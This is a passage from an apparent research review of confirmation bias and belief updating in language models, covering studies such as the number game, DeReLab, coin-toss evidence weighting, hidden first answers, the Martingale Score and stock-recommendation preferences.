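A model may also do well because the hidden rules are ones it would guess anyway. This explains much of the success of models run without thinking. With the ordinary prompt, all of GPT-4o's correct answers were first guesses, made before it had tested anything, so it never found a correct rule through 45 rounds of tests. Qwen3-32B without thinking was right on its first guess in 23% of games and eventually in 33%. The thinking models relied much less on first guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on its first guess in 9% of games and eventually in 73%.

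To control for the prior, Jhaveri and colleagues ran a shorter version that listed twelve possible rules and told the model that all were equally likely. The three Qwen3 models, with thinking on, had four tests in each of 96 games. Higher ratios were still modestly correlated with success (a rank correlation of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers conclude that the ratio reflects how well a model explores, not just how well its prior matches the rules. But the instruction may not have removed the models' own preferences among the twelve rules.

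The list also changed how the models tested rules. Even with the ordinary prompt, their ratios were between 0.55 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 in the main game. The shorter game differed in other ways, but the higher ratios suggest that the models had often tested one-sidedly because they had not come up with any alternatives. If so, the learned prior matters mainly because it influences which rule they come up with first, and less because it makes them avoid evidence against that rule.

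This version also suggests a rough target for the ratio. With twelve equally likely rules, the most informative test is a triple that fits exactly six of them. Such a triple would conflict with the current guess about half the time, giving a ratio of around 1. Qwen3-32B had exactly this ratio with the ordinary prompt. Think-in-Opposites doubled it to 2.05 but raised success only from 77% to 79%, so more incompatible tests are not always better.

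### Updates that support or defeat an answer

The number game shows how models look for evidence, while DeReLab, the set of exercises by Sadhu and colleagues, tests how they respond to contrary evidence. An exercise might start with the rule that tools are generally made of titanium and the fact that a Zibber is a tool. The correct answer to "Is the Zibber made of titanium?" is then "yes", but it changes to "no" if an update makes the Zibber an exception to the rule. After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a formal procedure computes the correct answer.

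The exercises involve either default reasoning or inheritance reasoning. Default reasoning uses chains of general rules that may have exceptions. In inheritance reasoning, properties pass down a hierarchy of kinds unless something blocks them. The experiments comprised 900 conversations with nine models, one of which was tested both with and without extended reasoning.

For turns where the model's previous answer was "yes", Sadhu and colleagues compared its accuracy after an update that supported this answer with its accuracy after one that defeated it. The difference is the bias gap. They also computed an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer after support by the odds after defeat. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For GPT-5.1, the odds were about 32 to 1 after support and 1 to 28 after defeat, a ratio of about 890.

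| Model | Correct after support (default) | Correct after defeat (default) | Odds ratio (default) | Bias gap in points (default) | Bias gap in points (inheritance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 891 | 93.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 93.3 | 67.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 26.5 | 66.8 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8% | 38.1% | 72.7 | 59.7 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 13.2 | 54.8 | 36.4 |
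| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 2.8 | 22.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 18.1 | 8.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 2.9 | 8.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.8 | −0.7 | 30.7 |

The odds ratio was undefined for one of the 20 combinations of model and exercise type, because GPT-5-mini made no errors after support. The difference was statistically significant in 17of the other 19. One of these 17 differences, for Qwen3-32B with reasoning, was only 0.8 points, which is too small to matter. The odds ratio can exaggerate a difference when a model makes almost no errors after support. For example, Gemma-4-31B has a much higher odds ratio than Llama-3.1-8B, though its gap is less than half as large.

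Reasoning nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap in default reasoning, but made the model's tests in the number game more one-sided. The two tasks differ in many ways, but a single tendency to protect beliefs would not easily produce both results. Seeking contrary evidence and accepting it seem to be separate abilities in these models, as they can be in people.

### Other explanations for the gap

A model could produce a large gap between scores after supporting and defeating updates without weighing any evidence, because its last answer was "yes" in both conditions and "yes" is still correct after a supporting update. A model that ignored every update and repeated "yes" 97% of the time would score 97% after supporting updates and 3% after defeating ones. GPT-5.1's scores in default reasoning are almost exactly the same.

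The two conditions also differ in difficulty. When an update supports the model's answer, the model can keep that answer without understanding the update, but when an update defeats it, the model has to work out which conclusion no longer holds and then change its answer. For both people and programs, retracting an answer may be harder than repeating it, even without any preference for the old belief.

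Sadhu and colleagues' analysis excluded turns in which a model had answered "no" and then received evidence for "yes". A model biased toward the word "yes" should do well on these turns, while one that tends to keep any earlier answer should do badly. Without them, the gap could reflect either tendency.

The inheritance exercises are evidence against a universal habit of repeating "yes", because GPT-5.1's gap fell from 93.5 points to 24.6 on these exercises and GPT-5-mini's almost disappeared. They are also evidence against a uniform confirmation bias. The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of exercise, as we would expect if some retractions are harder to work out.

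Some errors may come from caution. Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no", and they count "unknown" as a mistake where "no" is correct. But a reader who learns that the Zibber is an exception might reasonably say that its material is now unknown. GPT-5-mini was wrong after about 80% of defeating updates in default reasoning, but when the correct answer changed over a whole set of updates, it ended with its original answer only 2% of the time. The figures cover different turns, so they are not directly comparable, but they raise the possibility that the model often moved away from "yes" without reaching "no".

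### Recognising contrary evidence without acting on it

In default reasoning, the models also had to say whether each update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of defeating updates as weakening, but gave the correct yes-or-no answer after only 20% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that such models understand the evidence but fail to revise their conclusions.

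In everyday language, these two responses can be consistent. Someone whose confidence in a conclusion falls from 95% to 70% could say it was weakened and still answer "yes". "Weakening" is also compatible with "unknown". In the exercises, however, a defeating update removes the conclusion completely, so a model that treats the update as a reason for mild doubt has underestimated it or misunderstood the rules.

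A model may also get the label right by noticing a negative word. To check for this, Sadhu and colleagues tested models on updates that sounded negative but could have no effect because the conclusion had already failed. Llama-3.1-70B wrongly labelled 84% of these updates as weakening the conclusion, and Qwen3-32B 79%, so their correct labels elsewhere are weak evidence that they understood the updates. GPT-5-mini made this mistake only 7% of the time, so its labels seem to reflect the logic of the updates better. This makes it the clearest case of a model that recognises contrary evidence and still gives the wrong answer.

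The order of the questions also affected the results. Models normally answered the main question before labelling the update. When six models were given the reverse order, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating updates fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. Answering the main question first had evidently helped them label the update. The bias gap stayed about the same or grew in all six, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had shown no gap in default reasoning, now showed a 26-point gap. The original order therefore accounts for much of the models' apparent understanding of the updates, but not for their failure to revise. The six did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, which had the largest mismatches.

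### When old evidence counts too little

If models generally held on too firmly to what they already had reason to believe, earlier evidence should count for too much. *Same Answer, Different Future* measured this with coin tosses. A model sees a record of earlier tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the numbers of heads and tails, and then sees 16 new ones. The researchers calculate how many new tosses the old evidence is worth with the formula

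w = m × a / S.

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how much the final estimate changes with the share of heads in the old record, and S is how much it changes with the share in the new one. For a Bayesian observer with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones give a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 64.

Suppose the old record has 32 heads in 64 tosses and the new one has 12 in 16. The Bayesian estimate for the next toss is 45/82, or about 55% heads. If the old tosses count as only 20, the estimate rises to about 61%. If they count as 151, it falls to about 52%. The table gives the weights the researchers measured for 64 old tosses. Each range covers different models or wordings of the question.

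| Models and conditions | Weight as a full list | Weight as a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, direct answers | 20–53 | 9–151 |
| Three open models, after written reasoning | 58–67 | 58–67 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 67–72 | 39–49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reasoning off | 58–59 | 59–64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest reasoning setting | 66 | 66 |

When the open models saw a full list and answered directly, they always gave the old tosses too little weight, so new evidence moved them too far. Peterson and DuCharme found the opposite with people and coloured chips, where early draws had a lasting influence. Summaries produced errors in both directions.

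Other kinds of information could be harder to override with new evidence. The researchers sometimes replaced the record with a source's report of the coin's chance of heads. When they asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept to the report even after 16 tosses that contradicted it. When they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, it revised its estimate, although an ideal observer would base both answers on the same estimate. If they had asked only the first question, they might have concluded that the model failed to update on contrary evidence.

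The researchers propose that the models re-estimate the weight of the evidence from the text each time instead of storing a running count. As support, they report that when they blocked later parts of the text from drawing on the first 48 of 64 tosses in Llama-3.1-8B, the weight of the record fell to 29% of its former value, even though the model had processed the remaining tosses with the earlier ones in view. Written reasoning fixed the problem in three other models because they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. When they miscounted, the final answer usually followed the wrong count.

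The coin study and DeReLab may have opposite results because models in DeReLab see their own earlier "yes" in the conversation, while models in the coin study give no estimate before the new tosses arrive, so answer persistence cannot affect them. Models may therefore hold on to an answer they can see, but not to earlier evidence in general. The tasks are too different to settle this, since handling a logical exception also requires a kind of reasoning that updating on a coin toss does not.

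### Invented words and learned habits

No training text mentions Zibbers, so a bias in answers about them must come from a more general tendency. However, only the names in DeReLab are invented. Properties such as "tool" and "titanium" are real, and a model may treat some combinations of them as more plausible than others.

Sadhu and colleagues checked whether the names affect seven models' results by replacing them with names of real objects, such as "mandolin". In default reasoning and the simpler inheritance exercises, accuracy changed little and in no consistent direction. In branching hierarchies, all seven models did better with real names. This suggests that the errors do not require familiar names, but the comparison measured overall accuracy, not the bias gap.

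The number game uses familiar content throughout. Primes and even numbers are common topics in mathematical writing, so a model given 97-67-37 may well propose "all primes" before "all positive". The learned prior can influence which guess a model tests even if the tendency to test guesses one-sidedly is general.

A general tendency toward confirmation bias may itself come from pre-training. Explanations often illustrate a rule with examples that fit it, and people arguing in writing often repeat their conclusion after an objection. A model could learn both patterns and apply them to words it has never seen. Post-training could also teach a model to sound consistent, so separating the two sources would take experiments that change the training data.

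## Whether models hold to their own first answer

Whether a model's earlier answer is in the prompt may explain the contrast between DeReLab and the coin study. To test this, a researcher has to compare the model's responses to the same question with its first answer included and with it deleted. Deleting the answer is easy, so this test is simpler to run on models than on people, who can't be made to forget what they have just said.

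### Hiding the first answer

In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received the question again, with advice attributed to another language model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, oppose it, or give no answer. In half of the conditions, they also replaced the model's own first answer with "xx". The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

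Gemma switched to the other option in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when the answer was visible. After opposing advice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Some switches in the hidden condition happened by chance, because the program sampled each answer from the model's probabilities. The confidence scores avoid this problem. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma's confidence in its first choice was about right on average if that choice was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high if it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, the psychological term for favouring an option because one has chosen it.

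The model may keep its first answer because it copies the visible answer without rereading the question. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model switched in 74.5% of cases when shown the wrong answer, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer. It was therefore not copying blindly, though it still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Misleading advice may explain some of those cases.

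In another version, the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed the latitudes of all 400. The model switched answers in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, much as before. The model could not have learned anything about these cities in pre-training, so it can persist in an answer without having learned a prior for it.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then switched answers 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to stay consistent with one's own choices. However, they also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which they had not said about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may therefore have ignored the answer because it seemed unreliable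 rather than because it came from another model. Stating the same accuracy for both sources would help separate these explanations.

The researchers also suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that led to it, which resembles auto-suggestive delusion. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview had the same bias, but in GPT-4o it was slight when the advice opposed the model's first answer. In those cases, GPT-4o switched answers 87.9% of the time with its first answer hidden and 83.8% with it visible.

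### Too much weight for opposing advice

With the first answer hidden, the researchers could compare each change in confidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. The odds for b should fall from 4:1 to 12:7, which lowers the model's confidence to about 63%. On average, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the rule required, which in this example would leave it at 37% and make it switch to a. After supporting advice, its confidence rose only 1.095 times as far as it should have. The two ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

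The points at which Gemma abandoned its first answer show the same thing. A Bayesian reasoner choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's confidence in its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which a Bayesian keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
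| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed an answer in which it had 70% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss.

An overweighted prior would instead have made the model move too little after opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that the models did not show confirmation bias under these conditions, although they did hold to answers they could see. The two errors partly cancel out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first choice was 30 points too low with the answer hidden and 9 points too high with it visible. Researchers who always showed the answer would have found the model slightly overconfident in its first choice and missed how easily advice could sway it.

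The difference between opposing and supporting advice may be smaller than the ratios suggest, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. In the example above, supporting advice should raise confidence from 80% to 90%, so even a rise to 100% would be only 1.9 times the correct increase. This doesn't affect the finding that models gave opposing advice too much weight.

Kumaran and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on human preferences made the models too deferential. They did not test base models, so this remains a guess. They also point out that models that were simply deferential should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement.

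### Strong beliefs and one-sided reasoning

In that experiment, Gemma answered without first writing out its reasoning. Wan and colleagues studied whether an initial belief affects a chain of thought, using the probabilities of a model's direct answers as a proxy for the belief. They divide the process into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R).

Given a question, the model first writes a rationale and then chooses an answer. A belief could distort the rationale or the answer the model draws from it. To tell these apart, the study had four language models, each more advanced than the one tested, read each rationale and vote on which answer it supported.

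The questions came from five collections. CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and PIQA test everyday, social and physical knowledge, respectively, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and AQuA has algebra problems. The three models were Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. Reasoning helped most with algebra, where OLMo2's accuracy rose from 24% to 53%, but on CommonsenseQA, Mistral's accuracy fell from 71% to 69%.

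Wan and colleagues looked most closely at Mistral's answers to CommonsenseQA. When the model's direct answer was confident, its rationale tended to be shorter, with more support for one option and fewer reasons against the others. The rationale was also more likely to support the direct answer, and the final answer was more likely to stay right or stay wrong. They take this as strong evidence of confirmation bias.

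An easy question would produce the same pattern. If asked what people use to cut paper, a model should be confident in "scissors", and a good rationale would be short and would not dwell on "spoon". Ease cannot explain the cases in which a model was confidently wrong, but a misleading question can, because the association that makes a wrong answer probable may also suggest arguments for it, even if the answer itself does not influence them. The correlations also look stronger than they would for single questions, because the researchers grouped the questions by the model's confidence and averaged each group's results before calculating the correlations.

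Wan and colleagues expected reasoning to help more when the prompt supplied the facts needed to answer StrategyQA questions, since a model would then rely less on its beliefs. The gain from reasoning grew for Mistral, from 3.5 to 7.4 points, and for Llama, from 2.6 to 5.7 points, but it shrank for OLMo2. Supplying the facts also makes the reasoning easier, which could instead explain the larger gains.

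Swapping rationales between models comes closer to a causal test. One model wrote the rationale, and another had to answer from it. The researchers chose questions for which the rationale seemed sufficient to give an answer but contradicted the second model's direct answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the second model followed the rationale.

| Questions | Answering model | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
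|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

The answering model had not written the rationale, so it was not favoring its own text. But strong beliefs are also harder to overturn under Bayes' rule, and the researchers counted following the rationale as a success even if the rationale was wrong. To show a bias, they would have needed to know how reliable the rationales were and how far each one should have moved the answer.

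### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that does not require knowing how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. The test relies on a property of rational reasoners, who should not expect their beliefs to shift, on average, in either direction. If a forecaster is 70% sure of an event and expects to be 80% sure after more thought, the forecaster should already be 80% sure. New evidence may raise the 70% to 90% or lower it to 50%, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

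The researchers compare the belief before an update, b, with the change that follows, Δb, and fit a straight line through many such pairs:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε.

Here β₀ is a constant, ε is the part of the change the line does not explain, and the Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. The score should be close to zero for a rational reasoner. Suppose beliefs of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% move on average to 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. The changes are −6, −2, +2 and +6 points, so the change rises by 4 points for every 20 points of initial belief, and the score is 0.2. Beliefs on both sides of 50% have become more extreme, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

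GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 answered three kinds of question. They forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper based on its abstract and reviews. Each model answered under three system prompts, using either a chain of thought or a debate with a copy of itself.

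The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought set-ups. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.103 means that beliefs of 20% and 80% move about 6 points further apart with each step. DeepSeek R1 was the least prone to entrenchment. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

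Telling models to question their views made little difference to the average. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews in which the prompt told models to argue only for their existing view, even though that instruction should have entrenched them most.

More entrenched set-ups tended to make worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that baseline, while those near 0.04 did worse. The association remained when the researchers controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt, but they did not vary entrenchment independently, so something else could have caused both the entrenchment and the poor forecasts. For paper reviews, they found no clear link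 between entrenchment and accuracy, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

A positive score can also occur when a model starts out underconfident. Suppose a model initially gives 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these beliefs to 80% and 20%, the score is 2, even though the final beliefs match how often the claims are true. The poor forecasts suggest that underconfidence was not the main cause of the positive scores in forecasting, but opinion questions can't be checked this way.

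He and colleagues measured belief by having GPT-4o, as an independent observer, read the reasoning and give its own probability after each step. The score may therefore partly reflect how a reader responds to one-sided argument. Ratings from other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and ratings from two people correlated at 0.72 and 0.88. These correlations show that readers respond similarly, but they don't show that the model writing the text assigned those probabilities itself.

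### Persistence or an overweighted prior

Even a perfect measure of a model's beliefs would not show why it becomes entrenched in an answer. The model may be influenced by its earlier steps, which it can read as it writes the next one, or it may be giving the answer it would have given anyway. Both explanations usually predict the same answer, because a model's first answer is usually the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

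Answer persistence and overweighting of the prior predict different behavior when the model's first answer is unlikely. If a model gives option B a probability of 70% and option A 30%, it will choose A in about three conversations out of ten. Under answer persistence, it should hold to A in those conversations just as it holds to B in the others. If it overweights its prior, it should tend to go back to B.

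In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote the first answer for 22 open models, inserting "Yes" or "No" as the reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asking a different question about chess. Only one token differed between the two versions, so the model's prior was the same in both. In 21 of the models, the inserted word changed the probability of a "yes" to the next question by an average of 6 to 22 points. In the remaining model, the average change was 71 points.

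The direction of the effect varied between models and prompts, however. In three base models, an inserted "Yes" made another "yes" more likely for 63% to 93% of question pairs, compared with 44% to 52% in their instruction-tuned versions. In one later version of Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt described the model as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. In some cases it makes sense for one "yes" to make another less likely, because someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Still, these results do not suggest a general tendency to agree with earlier answers.

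Enough wrong answers in a conversation can make a model's prior nearly irrelevant. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models attempted each problem 50 times, with and without mistakes in their earlier turns. Gemma 2 9B's usual accuracy on a problem correlated at 0.30 with its accuracy after two wrong turns, but at −0.01 after ten, when it was no more likely to solve the problems it normally got right than the others. Correlations can also be low when a model gets almost everything wrong, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the answers.

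Models also repeat errors when their earlier answer is not in the context. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew separate answers to the same questions and found that two wrong answers were more likely to match when a model's reasoning mode was on. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, compared models' direct answers with their answers after full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Part of this range may reflect the number of answer options, since two wrong answers to a two-option question must match.

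The table shows what each design can separate.

| Design | Can answer persistence affect the result? | Can a learned prior for the answer affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer is hidden | No | Yes |
| The researcher writes the first answer | Yes | It is the same in every condition and cancels out |
| The cities are fictitious | Yes | No |
| Separate answers to the same question | No | Yes |
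| Another model writes the rationale | No | Yes |
| Martingale Score | Yes | Yes |

Even when only the prior can affect the result, its influence is not necessarily excessive. Only one of these designs, which hides the model's first answer and states the accuracy of the advice, also gives the correct Bayesian result for comparison. In that design, the models gave their priors too little weight relative to opposing advice.

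### Mistakes that lead to new mistakes

A wrong first answer can also lead a model to make further false claims. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so most of them did not result from a lack of knowledge.

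Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a simpler case that they call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong.

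Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier turns containing errors rose. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a history without errors but still did worse after one with errors.

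Sinha and colleagues suggest that models continue the pattern in their context. Text that already contains many wrong sums will probably contain more, and a larger model may be better at predicting this. The model would then be imitating its training data rather than holding to its own first answer.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or that removing earlier reasoning from the conversation may have helped them process each turn independently. The second explanation has some support, since the models did not mention earlier answers in their reasoning, and deleting the history also helped models without a thinking mode. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect.

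Thinking protects models less when the earlier text is a full attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models wrong solutions written by other models and told them to check these before solving the problem. On 132 difficult science questions, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 47% to 17%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers tested only on competition mathematics, lost at most about six points.

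Most models still did worse when told explicitly that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than their unaided solutions were. The models had not written these drafts, so a tendency to stick to their own answers cannot explain the effect. In the latitude experiment, an answer from another model had no such influence, but that answer was a single letter, with no argument that the model could reuse.

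Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solutions. Its accuracy fell over successive rounds, but taking a majority vote among separate attempts raised it.

### When reasoning models correct themselves

Reasoning models correct some of their errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted a mistake into a correct chain of thought and let the model continue. The model corrected the mistake in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. In the 45% of cases, the model did not use the false step in its text, which is a reason for caution when judging what a model believes from its written reasoning.

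Training for reasoning seems to help models correct some kinds of error. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious contradiction from those that come from checking a step before anything has visibly gone wrong. Only reasoning models consistently made the second kind. But *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from errors two to three times as often as instruction-tuned ones on step-by-step problems, and less often on the logic test LogiQA2.

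Models correct their errors less reliably after they have completed a solution. *FoE* (2026) reports that when researchers pointed to an early error, models fixed it in 67% of cases within their first solution. In later solutions, 64% of responses were false corrections and 31% were refusals to correct. Jhaveri and colleagues found signs that training on the number game also helps models revise wrong answers in mathematics, although some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

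A wrong answer that stays the same during reasoning is also less likely to be corrected later. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) checked models' current answers at intervals and let the models continue for another 256 tokens. Wrong answers that had appeared in every recent check became correct in 10% of continuations for a Qwen3 model and 5% for a DeepSeek model, compared with 31% and 28% for those that had appeared in fewer than half of the checks. Harder questions could explain this, because a model that cannot find the right solution may return to the same wrong one every time.

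Models show the behaviour most like human confirmation bias when they solve interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. According to *TuringSpace* (2026), a wrong belief usually formed in the first steps, and models often invented evidence for it. Even after they reached the correct solution and supported it with an observation or a calculation, they usually returned to the first belief. They had already found the contrary evidence, so a failure to search for it cannot explain the error. However, the first belief was already in the written reasoning, so the result does not show whether the models returned to it because of a learned expectation or because of their own earlier words.

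## Studies of models advising on investment, prices and policy

Requests for advice often have no single correct answer, unlike arithmetic or logic exercises, so researchers who study models as advisers usually compare a model's recommendations across several versions of the same request. They may add arguments that should change the advice, or alter a detail that should make little difference.

### Buying and selling stocks

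In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for biases that models had picked up in training for or against particular companies, then tested how strong those biases were. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for the previous five years, because the models' training data probably included a lot about them. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent reasons to buy and to sell each stock. Each reason included a prediction that the price would change by 5%, up for reasons to buy and down for reasons to sell.

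In the first test, each model saw equal numbers of reasons on both sides and had to answer "buy" or "sell". The researchers asked ten times per stock, with the reasons in random order, and calculated a preference score:

π = |B − S| / 10.

B and S are the numbers of "buy" and "sell" answers. A seven-to-three split gives a score of 0.4, and ten identical answers give 1. The table shows average scores.

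| Model | Sector with the lowest score | Sector with the highest score | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

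A model that answered at random would score about 0.25 on average, because ten random answers rarely split exactly five to five. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-24B therefore had fairly weak preferences.

Lee and colleagues conclude that most models prefer large companies, but their score ignores whether a model chose to buy or sell, so a model that always sold a stock would also score 1. The scores show only that most models answered more consistently about larger companies. This fits the researchers' explanation, a "popularity effect" in which more training text about a company produces a stronger prior. They did not measure the amount of training text, which would have been difficult because the models' developers have not published their training data. Llama 4 Scout's high scores in every sector could also come from a tendency to give the same answer whatever the company. *Exposing Product Bias in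 LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) gives more direct evidence of favouritism, since all seven models it tested consistently recommended particular products, such as Apple shares.

Lee and colleagues then took the group of stocks on which each model had the strongest preference and gave the model more reasons against that preference than for it, such as three against and two for. When all the reasons were against the preference, every model changed its recommendation almost every time. When some reasons supported it, the models changed their recommendations far less often. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 were especially unlikely to change theirs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so more readily.

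The researchers call this confirmation bias, but an unbiased reasoner with a strong prior would do the same, as with the conflicting passages in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of buying, and each reason changes the odds by a factor of 3. Three reasons to sell and two to buy would leave the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of buying, so the model should still buy. Three reasons to sell and none to buy would make the odds 3 to 1 in favour of selling, so it should sell.

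DeepSeek-V3's probabilities suggest that the opposing reasons did affect its answers. It gave its answers very high probability when the reasons were balanced, and much lower probability when most of them went against its preference. Lee and colleagues compare this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict their beliefs. A simpler explanation is that the model's confidence fell, but not by enough to change its recommendation.

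A further test, which is harder to explain in this way, set momentum arguments, which expect a recent price trend to continue, against contrarian arguments, which expect it to reverse. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four. The researchers then kept the number of arguments equal but raised the change predicted by the opposing side from 5% to as much as 15%. Even at 15%, most models changed their recommendation in fewer than 60% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had almost no initial preference, changed most often, while Qwen3-235B, which had the strongest, was among those that changed least often.

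Someone who takes the forecasts at face value should give a 15% fall more weight than a 5% rise, so this is the study's best evidence of an overweighted prior. But the prompt does not say how reliable the forecasts are, and a model may have good reason to doubt the more dramatic one. Lee and colleagues also accept that a reasoning model could compare the numbers, and then the test would measure calculation. The same objection applies to the models they tested, because those models may have failed to compare the numbers.

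Models can also be too ready to adopt someone else's view of a stock. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long reports by financial analysts, with and without the analyst's rating. The models agreed with the analysts significantly more often when the rating was included, and fake opinions influenced them too. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results. A rating usually supports only one side, and the models in their study also yielded when all the reasons supported the same side.

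### Existing plans and new ones

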